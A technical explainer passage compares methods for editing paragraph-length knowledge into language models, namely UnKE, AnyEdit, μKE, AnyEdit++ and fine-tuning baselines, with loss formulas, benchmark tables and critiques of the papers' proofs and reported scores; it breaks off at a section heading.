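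*ManiEdit* attributes the failure to using a single key-value pair, which it says is often insufficient for long text. That fits the result with several targets, but it can't be the whole explanation, because UnKE also uses just one target vector per text. The failure seems to come from combining one vector with a formula that only approximately reproduces it in use. ROME's key is an average, so the key in a real question will differ a little, and MEMIT accepts some error on the target by design. A slightly wrong vector may still make "Rome" the most probable next word, but it is less likely to get a hundred words right in a row. None of these papers tests this explanation directly.

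### The search for a target vector

UnKE divides the model after layer 7. Layers 1 to 7 process the question, and the remaining layers turn the result into an answer. Deng and colleagues call these parts the "key generator" and the "value generator". Their "key" is the hidden state between the two parts. This name can be confusing because the vector has the same role in the edit as the target value in ROME.

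Let $q$ be a question of $n$ tokens, $a$ the target text, and $h_n$ the hidden state of the question's last token after layer 7. UnKE looks for a vector $\delta$ that makes the target text as probable as possible when the computer adds it to $h_n$:

$$h^* = h_n + \delta^*, \qquad \delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta}\; -\log P_{h_n \to h_n + \delta}(a \mid q)$$

The subscript means the model runs with $h_n + \delta$ in place of $h_n$. The search takes 25 gradient steps, the same number Deng and colleagues gave ROME and MEMIT, so UnKE's lead doesn't come from a longer search.

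Each step runs the question and the whole target text through the model once to get the probability of every target token, then adjusts $\delta$. A longer text makes each step slower but doesn't add steps. The objective omits ROME's random prefixes, so each step processes one long text instead of a set of short prompts.

One vector can encode a paragraph. In Llama2-7B the vector has 4,096 numbers, and the model can use it for every token of the answer through attention in layers 8 to 32. The vector also doesn't need to encode every word, because the model can predict some words from its ordinary knowledge of English. For example, after "He has served as a city council", "member" is a likely continuation.

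### Training layer 7 to produce the vector

At this point the model can recite the text only while someone inserts $h^*$ by hand. UnKE therefore trains layer 7 for 50 more gradient steps, so that the layer produces $h^*$ whenever the model gets this question. It adjusts all of the layer's weights, in both the attention part and the MLP. Llama2-7B has about 202 million weights in that layer, while the single matrix that ROME changes has 45 million.

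The error that these steps reduce has three terms, set out here for one edit, following Deng and colleagues:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^{C}\sum_{p=1}^{P_i} \big\| f_{\theta}(t^i_{\le p}) - f_{\theta_0}(t^i_{\le p}) \big\|^2}_{\text{preservation}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j=1}^{n-1} \big\| f_{\theta}(q_{\le j}) - f_{\theta_0}(q_{\le j}) \big\|^2}_{\text{context}} + \underbrace{\big\| f_{\theta}(q_{\le n}) - h^* \big\|^2}_{\text{learning}}$$

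Here $\theta$ denotes the weights of layer 7, and $\theta_0$ denotes their values before the edit. $f_{\theta}(q_{\le j})$ is the layer's output at the question's $j$-th token, computed from layer 6's outputs for that token and the ones before it. The $t^i$ are $C$ sample texts, and $P_i$ is the number of tokens in $t^i$.

The learning term measures how far the layer's output at the last token of the question is from the target vector $h^*$.

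The context term keeps the hidden states of the question's other tokens at their original values. With a 12-token question, it holds 11 vectors in place while the learning term moves one. UnKE found $h^*$ by running the model with those original hidden states. If they change, the later layers get a different context, and $h^*$ may no longer lead to the target text.

The preservation term does the same for unrelated text. UnKE draws 20 random samples from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers for training chat models, and penalises changes in the layer's output at any of their tokens. The theory calls for samples of the model's original training text, so Alpaca is a stand-in. Deng and colleagues draw a new set at each "optimization iteration". If that means each of the 50 steps, one edit uses up to 1,000 texts, still far fewer than ROME and MEMIT normally take from Wikipedia.

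Before the first step, the weights have their old values, so the preservation and context terms are zero and the learning term alone determines the first change to the layer. That change disturbs the outputs for other tokens, and from then on the other two terms counteract the disturbance.

None of the terms covers the tokens of the target paragraph. The new layer 7 processes these tokens as the model writes them, but the search for $h^*$ used the old one. UnKE relies on the preservation term to keep the two layers' outputs for these tokens similar, and its scores suggest that this usually works.

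UnKE takes 75 gradient steps, but some require more computation than others. Each search step sends the error back through 25 layers, from layer 32 to layer 8. A training step in principle has to send it back through only layer 7, because the training error depends only on that layer's inputs and outputs. Comparing step counts alone therefore overstates how much more computation UnKE needs than ROME.

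### Why a formula can't do this step

MEMIT can use a formula because it changes a matrix whose output is simply the matrix times the key. A version with one-number keys shows how this works. Suppose that a single weight $w$ should turn the old key 1 into 2 and the new key 2 into 6. The squared error is

$$(w - 2)^2 + (2w - 6)^2$$

The error is smallest where its derivative is zero. This gives $10w = 28$, so $w = 2.8$, without trial and error. With matrices the algebra is longer, but Meng and colleagues still get an equation in which the unknown weights appear only to the first power, and they solve it by inverting one matrix.

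A whole layer doesn't have this property. Suppose the output is $b\,\sigma(ak)$, with two weights $a$ and $b$ and a nonlinear function $\sigma$ between them, as in an MLP. The derivative of the error contains products of $a$ and $b$, and $a$ also appears inside $\sigma$, so in general we can't rearrange the equations to find the best values. The attention part adds its own nonlinear function and more products of weights. Jiang and colleagues therefore say that a closed-form solution isn't feasible for UnKE, and they use gradient descent instead.

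ROME and MEMIT can reuse the statistics matrix $C$, but no such matrix summarises old texts for a nonlinear layer, so UnKE has to run real texts through the layer during each edit. It avoids MEMIT's long preparation but needs more gradient steps per edit. UnKE also lacks ROME's guarantee of hitting the target exactly for the edited key, because it uses gradient descent instead of a formula, and 50 steps may stop short of the best solution.

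### What each part of UnKE contributes

Deng and colleagues removed parts of UnKE one at a time and repeated the test on Llama2-7B-Chat. The last column is the score on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, where the unedited model got 29.78.

| Version of UnKE | Similarity, original / reworded question | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 99.61 / 93.09 | 29.68 |
| Trains only the MLP | 95.43 / 87.87 | 29.77 |
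| Trains only the attention part | 92.66 / 81.62 | 29.71 |
| No preservation term | 99.00 / 94.94 | 29.44 |
| No context term | 21.19 / 26.27 | 29.52 |
| Neither of these terms | 9.32 / 9.79 | 27.62 |

Training the MLP alone closes about four-fifths of the gap between MEMIT's 75.9 and the complete version's 99.6, and training the attention part as well closes the rest. Deng and colleagues read these results as support for the view that knowledge is spread across both parts. The results could equally mean that 50 steps work better when the editor has more weights to adjust. Xiong and colleagues needed only one matrix, which favours the second explanation.

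The context term matters most by far. Without it, similarity falls from 99.6 to 21.2, far below what newer models score with no edit, so the model must be writing something close to nonsense. The 20 Alpaca texts evidently can't prevent this, since they don't include the question being edited, and the learning term probably disturbs that question's earlier tokens most.

The published ROUGE scores for this version can't be right by the usual definitions. ROUGE-L, which counts words that match in the same order, is 46.5, while ROUGE-1, which counts shared words in any order, is 10.3. Any word that counts toward ROUGE-L also counts toward ROUGE-1, so ROUGE-L can't be higher. The collapse is still clear from the similarity and ROUGE-1 scores.

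Dropping the preservation term slightly lowers the score on the original question, but raises the score on the reworded question from 93.1 to 94.9 and ROUGE-L on reworded questions from 77.7 to 83.2. Deng and colleagues describe the overall effect as a degradation and point to the lower MMLU score. The term may limit how far an edit spreads, which would protect unrelated answers but make the new text harder for the model to recall when a question is reworded.

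MMLU is weak evidence here. Its questions have four options, so guessing gets about 25 per cent right, and a model that starts at 29.78 can fall only about five points before it is no better than guessing. Even the version that can no longer answer the edited question dropped by only 0.26 points.

### Why layer 7?

Deng and colleagues tried every layer from 5 to 12. These are some of the results:

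| Trained layer | Similarity, original / reworded question | ROUGE-L, original / reworded question |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98.3 / 90.2 | 94.6 / 69.6 |
| 7 | 99.6 / 93.1 | 98.7 / 77.7 |
| 8 | 99.6 / 94.3 | 98.7 / 82.1 |
| 10 | 95.5 / 91.8 | 85.4 / 72.7 |
| 12 | 87.5 / 84.9 | 63.6 / 57.2 |

Layer 8 did as well as layer 7 on the original questions and better on the reworded ones, so layer 7 is a reasonable choice but not clearly the best. Performance drops quickly after layer 9. Deng and colleagues suggest that by then the hidden state already contains information about the model's old answer, which makes it hard to change. A later layer also leaves fewer layers to turn the vector into text (20 after layer 12, compared with 25 after layer 7).

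These results also show the limits of the MEMIT experiment with different starting layers. Moving the edit made little difference there, but MEMIT barely worked on paragraphs. With an editor that does work on them, moving the edit from layer 7 to layer 12 lowers ROUGE-L by 35 points.

### Results on newer models and other tests

Xiong and colleagues repeated the comparison on Llama3-8B and added AlphaEdit. The last column measures locality, so 100 would mean no change.

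| Editor | Similarity, original / reworded question | ROUGE-L, original / reworded question | ROUGE-L, unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 81.8 / 80.5 | 45.2 / 42.4 | 47.9 |
| MEMIT | 75.9 / 74.4 | 29.8 / 28.5 | 60.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 73.8 / 72.6 | 26.8 / 25.9 | 63.1 |
| UnKE | 98.4 / 93.7 | 93.3 / 79.3 | 53.9 |

AlphaEdit disturbs unrelated answers least, but its protection of old knowledge doesn't help it store a paragraph. UnKE changes unrelated answers more than MEMIT or AlphaEdit but less than ROME, even though it trains far more weights than ROME, so its preservation and context terms seem to work fairly well. Still, UnKE's score of 53.9 after a single edit means that the wording of unrelated answers changed a good deal.

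The exact scores depend on the setup. On the same test and the same model, Jiang and colleagues got 72.2 for ROME and Xiong and colleagues got 81.8. The two groups agree to within a point for UnKE on Llama3-8B. But for UnKE on Qwen2.5-7B with reworded questions, Jiang and colleagues report a ROUGE-L of 67.0 and Xiong and colleagues report 51.3.

Reworded questions are UnKE's main weakness on this kind of test. On the CounterFact part of AKEW, Xiong and colleagues measured a ROUGE-L of 98.0 for the original questions and only 34.1 for the reworded ones. The unedited model scored 5.5 on the reworded questions, so the edit has some effect, but usually not enough for the model to recite the text. This problem is much less visible on UnKEBench because its rewordings are mild. UnKE also does much worse on UnKEBench's short sub-questions than on recitation, with a FactScore of 42.5.

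UnKE can also edit short facts, but with some side effects. On KEBench, it beat ROME by 16 points on the original questions. KEBench also includes questions about the old and new objects, such as where Truss and Sunak were born, and the edit should not change those answers. Deng and colleagues found that accuracy on the old object was 90.4 per cent after UnKE's edits and 96.8 per cent after ROME's. On the new object, it was 68.8 per cent for UnKE and 76.8 per cent for ROME. UnKE's edits also succeeded slightly less often than ROME's on ZsRE, a set of short questions and answers, at 95.2 per cent against 96.8 per cent.

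UnKE's recitation also gets worse once a text is long enough, so Jiang and colleagues split the text into pieces and gave each piece its own target vector.

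## What does editing a text chunk by chunk add?

AnyEdit, built by Jiang and colleagues, cuts the target text into chunks of 40 or 50 tokens and finds a separate target vector for each one. This lets MEMIT's formula make a model recite a paragraph the model would otherwise garble. Two later editors also work in chunks, but μKE changes the objective used to find each vector, and AnyEdit++ changes where the chunks begin.

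### Why longer texts are harder to edit

Jiang and colleagues cut sample texts to different lengths and edited each version into Llama3-8B. They used causal tracing to measure how much disturbing the question changed the probability of the target text. As the target got longer, this probability shift shrank and the edits worked less well. In a separate test on EditEverything, MEMIT and AlphaEdit got much worse once the target was longer than about 30 tokens. UnKE also got worse as the target got longer.

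Their explanation is that the links between tokens weaken with distance, so changing one hidden state in the question has little influence on words 100 tokens later. Tian and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama-3.1-8B when they calculated how much a tiny change to each hidden state would affect the last token's final hidden state. The effect fell by orders of magnitude beyond a distance of a few tokens. A change at the last token passes through the layers almost intact because each layer only adds to the hidden state, but a change at an earlier token can reach the last token only through attention, which divides its weight among all the tokens so far.

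These measurements don't prove that one vector is too weak to control a long text. UnKE uses a single vector and gets nearly every word of a paragraph right. The calculation by Tian and colleagues covers tiny changes, while these editors may add a vector three or four times as long as the hidden state. The probability shift is also hard to interpret, because a long text has a tiny probability to begin with, so any shift looks tiny however strongly the question influences each word.

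A more cautious conclusion is that the vector has to be more accurate to affect more distant tokens. MEMIT's approximation of the target vector may be good enough for 30 tokens but not for 100.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that start with a fully masked answer and gradually fill it in. MEMIT-style edits to these models also get weaker as the target gets longer, but for a different reason. The search for a vector only covers the fully masked answer, so revealing a single correct token can disrupt an edit that worked before.

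### AnyEdit on a 120-token answer

Suppose the target answer has 120 tokens and the chunk size is 40. AnyEdit runs three searches:

| Search | Hidden state it changes | Text the model receives | Text it should predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Last token of the question | Question | Tokens 1–40 |
| 2 | Token 40 of the answer | Question and tokens 1–40 | Tokens 41–80 |
| 3 | Token 80 of the answer | Question and tokens 1–80 | Tokens 81–120 |

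Let $X$ be the question, $Y_k$ the $k$-th chunk, and $h_k$ the hidden state of the last token before that chunk. Each search solves

$$\delta_k^* = \arg\min_{\delta}\; -\log P_{h_1+\delta_1^*,\,\dots,\,h_{k-1}+\delta_{k-1}^*,\,h_k+\delta}\,(Y_k \mid X, Y_1, \dots, Y_{k-1})$$

The subscript lists the hidden states that the editor changes. *ManiEdit* explains that the vectors from earlier searches stay in place during later ones, so the third search runs on a model that already has the first two changes. The editor also supplies the correct earlier text, so the model doesn't have to generate it.

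Each search takes up to 25 gradient steps, so the three searches for this answer take up to 75. If the question is 20 tokens long and each run stops at the end of its chunk, the searches process 60, 100 and 140 tokens per step, for a total of 300. A single search over the whole answer would process 140 tokens per step. Chunking therefore roughly doubles this part of the computation, although Jiang and colleagues measured only about a quarter more time per edit.

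AnyEdit changes the weights only after it has all three keys and all three target values. It puts them into MEMIT's formula together, as if they belonged to three separate facts.

A variant called AnyEdit* finds its vectors in the same way but writes them into the model as UnKE does, by training layer 7 to produce all three. AnyEdit and AnyEdit* are therefore chunk-by-chunk versions of MEMIT and UnKE, respectively.

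When someone asks the edited model the question, the last token of the question triggers the first vector and the model starts to recite. If it gets the first 40 tokens right, token 40 produces the key that triggers the second vector, and so on. But a wrong word changes the text before the next trigger, so the key may no longer match.

*μKE* (Su, Huang and colleagues, 2025) includes an example of chunk-by-chunk editing going wrong. A Qwen2.5-7B model edited with AnyEdit to produce a poem about rain got the first line right but wrote "so spread" instead of "widespread" in the second, well before the end of the first 50-token chunk. The output never returned to the target text and had four stanzas instead of three.

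Jiang and colleagues report that AnyEdit's performance stays stable as texts get longer, but *DynEdit* divides the UnKEBench texts into four groups by length and finds that AnyEdit does worse on the longer ones. AnyEdit's errors also build up towards the end of a text.

With shorter chunks, each vector has to encode less text. Jiang and colleagues found that performance fell once chunks passed a certain length, but that smaller chunks took more time. They recommend chunks of 40 tokens for most purposes.

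### What the mutual-information argument proves

Jiang and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that AnyEdit can update any knowledge in a model. It uses mutual information, written $I(X;Y)$, which measures how much knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. They split the information about the whole text into one term per chunk, and conclude that each term depends on only one changed hidden state $h_k'$:

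$$I(X;Y \mid H') = \sum_{k=1}^{K} I(X, Y_{<k};\, Y_k \mid h_k')$$

Here $H'$ stands for all the changed hidden states together, and $Y_{<k}$ for the chunks before chunk $k$.

The split into chunks follows from a standard chain rule, but the rest of the derivation has gaps. It starts from the claim that making the target text more probable is equivalent to maximising mutual information. The proof omits a term on the grounds that it doesn't affect the choice of hidden state, but this term contains the hidden state. If the changed hidden state made the target text certain, for instance, no uncertainty would be left for the question to reduce, so the mutual information would be zero, not at its maximum.

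To reach the final formula, the proof also drops $I(Y_{<k};\, Y_k \mid h_k')$, the information that earlier chunks carry about the next one. The stated reason is that the question is given, but knowing the question doesn't make this term zero. In ordinary prose, earlier sentences carry a lot of information about what follows.

Finally, while the editor is still choosing the vector, a chunk's changed hidden state can influence later tokens through attention. The argument assumes that it has no further influence once the chunk's text is known.

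The product rule for tokens also works for chunks, so multiplying the probability of each chunk, given the ones before it, gives the probability of the whole text. If an edit gives each of three chunks a probability of 0.95, the whole text has a probability of about 0.86. Editing the chunks in order is therefore a sensible way to edit the whole. But the rule doesn't guarantee that a good vector exists for every chunk, or that one weight change can reproduce all the vectors accurately, so both need to be tested experimentally.

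### How much chunks improve MEMIT and UnKE

Jiang and colleagues tested each editor with and without chunks. The table gives ROUGE-L for original and reworded questions:

| Model | Editor | UnKEBench | AKEW (CounterFact) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | MEMIT | 30.5 / 28.7 | 32.2 / 16.1 |
| Llama3-8B | AnyEdit | 93.0 / 85.9 | 95.9 / 46.0 |
| Llama3-8B | UnKE | 93.3 / 78.4 | 98.4 / 32.9 |
| Llama3-8B | AnyEdit* | 99.7 / 85.8 | 99.98 / 45.3 |
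| Qwen2.5-7B | MEMIT | 38.0 / 34.1 | 39.0 / 25.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AnyEdit | 94.9 / 80.0 | 95.1 / 43.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | UnKE | 91.0 / 67.0 | 90.4 / 29.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AnyEdit* | 98.8 / 82.6 | 99.0 / 33.0 |

These figures come from the paper's detailed tables. Its main table lists a ROUGE-L of 95.60 for AnyEdit on reworded UnKEBench questions with Llama3-8B, but the detailed table lists 95.60 as the similarity score and 85.91 as ROUGE-L, so the main table probably has a copying error.

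On UnKEBench with Llama3-8B, editing chunk by chunk triples MEMIT's ROUGE-L score and brings it level with UnKE's. UnKE gains less on the original questions because it already did well on them without chunking.

Editors still do poorly on reworded questions, and none in the table reaches 50 on CounterFact. Editing chunk by chunk helps with these questions, but every chunk after the first depends on the model starting the recitation correctly.

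The results are also less certain than they look in the table. Su and colleagues reran AnyEdit* on Qwen2.5-7B with the best published settings and got a ROUGE-L of 51.0 on reworded UnKEBench questions. The original paper reported 82.6 for AnyEdit* and 67.0 for UnKE without chunks, so it is unclear whether chunks help or hurt in this case.

### μKE: making early vectors help with later text

AnyEdit chooses the first vector only for its effect on the first chunk. But that vector stays in place while the model writes the rest of the answer, and it can affect later tokens through attention. Su and colleagues argue that AnyEdit therefore breaks the dependence of later text on earlier updates.

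"Breaks" is a little strong, because the first vector still influences the later chunks. AnyEdit searches for each vector without accounting for its effect on later chunks, though later searches can adapt to the earlier vectors.

Su and colleagues compare AnyEdit's gradients with those of an editor that optimises all the vectors together for the whole text. With joint optimisation, the gradient for the first vector includes a term for every later chunk as well as the first, while AnyEdit's includes only the term for the first. Joint optimisation worked less well in their experiments. They suspect the search is harder because there are more values to optimise and each vector's length is limited.

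μKE keeps the searches in order but gives each one a nested objective, like a set of Matryoshka dolls. For a text with three chunks, the first vector has to make chunk 1 probable, then chunks 1 and 2 together, then all three:

$$\mathcal{L}(\delta_1) = -\frac{1}{3}\Big[\lambda_1 \log P(Y_1) + \lambda_2 \log P(Y_1, Y_2) + \lambda_3 \log P(Y_1, Y_2, Y_3)\Big]$$

These probabilities are conditional on the question. If every $\lambda$ is 1, chunk 1 counts three times for the first vector, chunk 2 twice and chunk 3 once. For the second vector, chunk 2 counts twice and chunk 3 once, and for the third, only chunk 3 counts. Early chunks get more weight because later vectors can't correct them.

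μKE sets the $\lambda$ values separately for each text. It takes three trial steps and measures the cosine similarity between the gradient for the first chunk and the gradient for each longer stretch. It then sets each stretch's $\lambda$ to 2 minus its average similarity. For example, if the longer stretches have average similarities of 0.8 and 0.5, the $\lambda$ values are 1, 1.2 and 1.5. The weights of the three chunks then change from 3, 2 and 1 to 3.7, 2.7 and 1.5, which gives the last chunk relatively more influence. This is meant to stop the search from neglecting stretches that would move the vector in a different direction from the first chunk.

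Su and colleagues tested μKE with MEMIT's formula, and a version called μKE* with UnKE's layer training. These are their UnKEBench results, including their own reruns of AnyEdit:

| Model | Editor | BLEU, original / reworded question | ROUGE-L, original / reworded question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | AnyEdit | 77.9 / 66.3 | 90.4 / 80.5 |
| Llama3-8B | μKE | 90.2 / 76.7 | 91.8 / 77.6 |
| Llama3-8B | AnyEdit* | 99.5 / 73.0 | 99.6 / 77.5 |
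| Llama3-8B | μKE* | 99.8 / 77.8 | 99.8 / 80.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AnyEdit | 86.9 / 64.9 | 91.7 / 71.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | μKE | 96.3 / 75.4 | 97.0 / 75.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AnyEdit* | 96.1 / 47.2 | 97.3 / 51.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | μKE* | 99.3 / 50.7 | 99.2 / 48.3 |

μKE's headline improvement of 12.3 points on Llama3-8B is in BLEU. ROUGE-L rose by only 1.4 points on the same answers and fell by 2.9 on reworded questions. μKE clearly does better on the original questions, but whether it does better on reworded ones depends on the measure.

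μKE also gets more vectors than AnyEdit in this comparison because it uses smaller chunks, with 30 tokens instead of 40 on Llama3-8B and 20 instead of 50 on Qwen2.5-7B. For a 120-token answer on Qwen2.5-7B, μKE gets six vectors and AnyEdit gets three. Smaller chunks help AnyEdit too. In a fairer test, every method used 20-token chunks, the same learning rate and 25 steps. Text length still affected μKE's BLEU scores less than AnyEdit's, so the nested objective does seem to help.

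μKE can damage other abilities, though. Su and colleagues used IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions in a prompt. Under strict scoring, the unedited Qwen2.5-7B got 70.2 per cent, compared with 65.6 after AnyEdit and 60.9 after μKE. The versions that train a whole layer left the score almost unchanged, at 70.9 for AnyEdit* and 70.6 for μKE*.

### AnyEdit++: cutting at surprising tokens

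A fixed chunk size can cut a text in awkward places. Tian and colleagues show an example in which AnyEdit splits the phrase "the product of 2 and 3" just before the 2. AnyEdit++ instead starts chunks at tokens that the unedited model finds hard to predict. It measures this with surprisal:

$$S(y_t) = -\log_2 P(y_t \mid X, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

A token with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of one in a thousand has a surprisal of about 10 bits. Tian and colleagues call their method "Bayesian surprise", a term that normally refers to how much a new observation changes a set of beliefs. They treat surprisal, which only measures how unexpected a token was, as a substitute that takes little compute. But a predictable word such as "of" has low surprisal and can still completely change the model's predictions for what comes next.

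For an answer of $L$ tokens, AnyEdit++ picks the $L/40$ most surprising tokens, rounding up, and starts a chunk at each one. A 120-token answer gets three chunks, as it does with 40-token windows, but they might start at tokens 2, 47 and 95. If AnyEdit++ picks none of the first three tokens, it replaces its least surprising pick with the most surprising of those three, because otherwise a long opening stretch might have no vector of its own. It then searches for vectors and updates the weights as AnyEdit does. The only extra work is running the model once to calculate the surprisals.

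Tian and colleagues justify these cuts with a bound on interference between chunks. MEMIT's formula writes all the vectors at once, so the change meant for one chunk can leak into another. For chunk $j$, the change that the model actually produces is

$$\hat{\delta}_j = \delta_j\,(k_j^{\top} A k_j) + \sum_{t \neq j} \delta_t\,(k_t^{\top} A k_j), \qquad A = \Big(\lambda C + \sum_{i} k_i k_i^{\top}\Big)^{-1}$$

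The sum on the right is the interference. Its length is at most $\sum_{t \neq j} \|\delta_t\|\,|k_t^{\top} A k_j|$, so it should be small if the keys are very different from each other.

Suppose two keys have length 1 and $\lambda C$ is the identity matrix. If the keys are at right angles, each chunk gets 50 per cent of the change it needs and none of the other chunk's. If their cosine similarity is 0.8, each chunk gets about 40 per cent of its own change plus 24 per cent of the other chunk's.

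The bound is correct, but it doesn't depend on surprisal, so it would support any way of cutting the text that produces different keys. Tian and colleagues also say that the interference is proportional to the cosine similarity of the keys, which is true only if $A$ weights all directions equally. In practice it doesn't, because the model uses some directions much more than others, and $C$ reflects this.

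Their evidence that surprising tokens make good boundaries is therefore mainly experimental. On EditEverything, the average similarity between the texts of different chunks was 0.509 with AnyEdit++ and 0.594 with fixed windows. The keys also looked less alike. Average BLEU scores after editing were as follows:

| Model | MEMIT | AnyEdit | AnyEdit++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42.6 | 72.6 | 75.0 |
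| Llama-2-7B | 26.6 | 42.3 | 50.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.5 | 81.8 | 85.3 |

AnyEdit++ makes one chunk per 40 tokens, so extra vectors are unlikely to explain its lead over AnyEdit. That lead is much smaller than AnyEdit's lead over MEMIT, but it appears on all three models. Scores rose most for code on Llama-2-7B, from 50.8 to 70.5, and fell slightly for biology and news on Qwen2.5-7B. AnyEdit++ also did better than AnyEdit on 300 mathematics problems with long worked solutions, most of which are longer than any text in EditEverything.

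### Other ways to place the chunks

*ManiEdit* criticises AnyEdit and AnyEdit++ for ignoring where a key lies among the model's other keys. The last token before a chunk mixes information from many earlier tokens, so its key may be close to average and hard to change without affecting others. ManiEdit instead looks for keys with a high leverage score, $k^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}k$, where $\Sigma$ is the average of $kk^{\top}$ over ordinary text. These keys point in directions the model rarely uses. According to the paper's proof, doubling a key's leverage halves the minimum disturbance that a given change can cause, measured as a weighted sum of squares.

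The researchers tested this idea separately by adding it to EvoEdit, which handles long series of edits and had been using AnyEdit's fixed windows. ROUGE-L on reworded questions improved in all six combinations of model and test set, by up to 13 points.

*DynEdit* uses overlapping windows and moves them forward in smaller steps where the unedited model is more uncertain about the next token. It also gives uncertain tokens more weight and, like μKE, includes the rest of the text in each search. On UnKEBench with Llama3-8B, its MEMIT-based version gets a BLEU of 91.6 on original questions and 80.3 on reworded ones. The paper compares this with AnyEdit's 77.9 and 66.3. Against the same AnyEdit scores, μKE had already reached 90.2 and 76.7, which is most of the improvement on original questions.

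Where the text is cut matters much less for some other methods. Tian and colleagues tried their cuts with fine-tuning on Llama-3.1-8B, but fine-tuning already averaged a BLEU of 99.9 on EditEverything without them.

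## Can fine-tuning a single layer match the specialised editors?

Fine-tuning's near-perfect score on EditEverything is surprising, because the first papers on paragraph editing found it to be one of the worst methods. Most of the difference comes from a correction to how the training error is computed. With that correction, a model with one fine-tuned matrix recites a paragraph as accurately as a model edited with AnyEdit*, and it does better on reworded questions. The main drawback is that its answers to unrelated questions often change more than the AnyEdit* model's.

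### The baseline that failed

Fine-tuning is ordinary training on new text, using gradient steps to adjust the weights directly. The usual baseline in editing papers is a version called FT-L. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes FT-L as training the MLP of one layer, chosen by causal tracing, while limiting how far any single weight can move.

Deng and colleagues measured a similarity score of 11.6 and a ROUGE-L of 7.3 for FT-L on UnKEBench with Llama2-7B-Chat. Jiang and colleagues measured 40.3 and 11.4 with Llama3-8B. Llama3-8B scores 63.2 and 23.7 without any edit, so FT-L made its answers worse.

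Deng and colleagues also tested AdaLoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains small add-on matrices. It scored 87.3 for similarity, well above ROME and MEMIT, which already suggested that fine-tuning in general wasn't the problem.

Xiong and colleagues found that the biggest problem with FT-L was its loss, the error that training tries to reduce. In their setup, FT-L computes the loss only at the last token of the prompt, while a variant called FT-M computes it over every token of the answer. Yang and colleagues instead describe FT-L as using only the last token of the answer. A model can't learn a sequence from either version of the FT-L loss.

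### Why one position isn't enough

Suppose the answer to the question about George Rankin is "Rankin served on the council", with one token per word. The model has to make five correct predictions to recite it. The last three columns show which of these predictions each loss trains.

| Text after the question so far | Next token | Loss at last prompt token | Loss on last answer token | Loss on all answer tokens |
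|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | Rankin | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rankin | served | No | No | Yes |
| Rankin served | on | No | No | Yes |
| Rankin served on | the | No | No | Yes |
| Rankin served on the | council | No | Yes | Yes |

The loss over all five tokens is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\log P(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

and it reaches zero only when the model predicts each word correctly from the ones before it.

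At the last prompt token, the model produces one set of probabilities, for the first word of the answer. If the loss compares these with "Rankin" alone, the model learns how to begin the answer but not how to continue it. If the loss compares them with all five words, the best the model can do is give each word a probability of one fifth, so the average loss cannot fall below $\log 5$, about 1.61, however long the training runs. The model is then as likely to start with "council" as with "Rankin", and it hasn't learned the word order.

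A loss on the last answer token has the opposite problem, because it trains the model to write "council" after "Rankin served on the" but not to write those four words.

All three losses are the same when the answer is a single token, such as "Sheffield". This may be why the problem got little attention while researchers were editing short facts.

EasyEdit, an open-source library of editing methods, added FT-M in March 2024 after a user's suggestion. According to its release note, FT-M uses a cross-entropy loss, the same kind as in the formula above, on the target answer and masks the original text. The model still reads the question, but the question's tokens don't count towards the loss. The note also says that FT-M outperforms the FT-L implementation in ROME. Two later papers, by Deng and colleagues in May 2024 and Jiang and colleagues in 2025, still reported results for FT-L.

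The difference is just as large for short facts. When Yang and colleagues wrote 1,000 facts from ZsRE into Llama3-8B one after another, FT-M succeeded on 75.3 per cent of them and FT-L on none. Their setup may have lowered FT-L's score, because they added an end-of-text marker to every answer. If FT-L trains only on the last token, it would have taught the model to produce that marker rather than the answer.

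### Loss, layers, components and chat template

Xiong and colleagues then varied four choices when editing Llama3-8B with paragraphs from the CounterFact part of AKEW. They compared a loss on one token with a loss on the whole answer, and training a single middle layer with training all 32. They also varied which matrices to train. The down-projection is the second matrix in an MLP, which ROME edits, while the query and value matrices are in the attention part. All of these runs used the chat template, and the table gives their ROUGE-L scores.

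| Trained matrices | Layers | Loss | Original / reworded question | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down-projection | One | One token | 12.2 / 10.9 | 41.8 |
| Down-projection | One | Whole answer | 99.99 / 65.5 | 48.5 |
| Query and value | One | Whole answer | 99.98 / 66.0 | 44.7 |
| All three | One | Whole answer | 100.0 / 54.4 | 47.2 |
| Down-projection | All | Whole answer | 13.5 / 13.0 | 27.1 |
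| Query and value | All | Whole answer | 88.4 / 83.3 | 17.0 |

Correcting the loss while training the same weights raises the score on original questions from 12 to almost 100. Within a single layer, the choice of which matrices to train makes no difference to the score on original questions and a modest difference on the other two kinds. Training the down-projection gives the best average over all three kinds, but it beats training the query and value matrices by only about one point.

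Training every layer usually ruins the model. Training the query and value matrices in every layer gives the best score on reworded questions, but the similarity score on unrelated questions is only 13.6, so the training has badly damaged the model's other answers. The learning rate could be part of the problem, because Xiong and colleagues list a single rate for direct fine-tuning, and a rate that suits one layer may be far too large for 32.

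The good scores reported for training all three matrices in every layer are hard to believe and may come from a mislabelled row. They are within 0.3 points of the scores for training the query and value matrices in a single layer, but training either the down-projections or the query and value matrices in every layer does severe damage.

The fourth choice is whether to use the chat template, the markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply. Chat models are trained with these markers, so editing without them means training on an unfamiliar format. For AdaLoRA, adding the template raised ROUGE-L on reworded questions from 33.1 to 75.2. Xiong and colleagues also report a large gain for direct fine-tuning, but the scores they list for it without the template are identical to AlphaEdit's scores for a different model on a different test. This is almost certainly a copying error,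 so the size of the gain is unknown.

### The FT-UKE recipe

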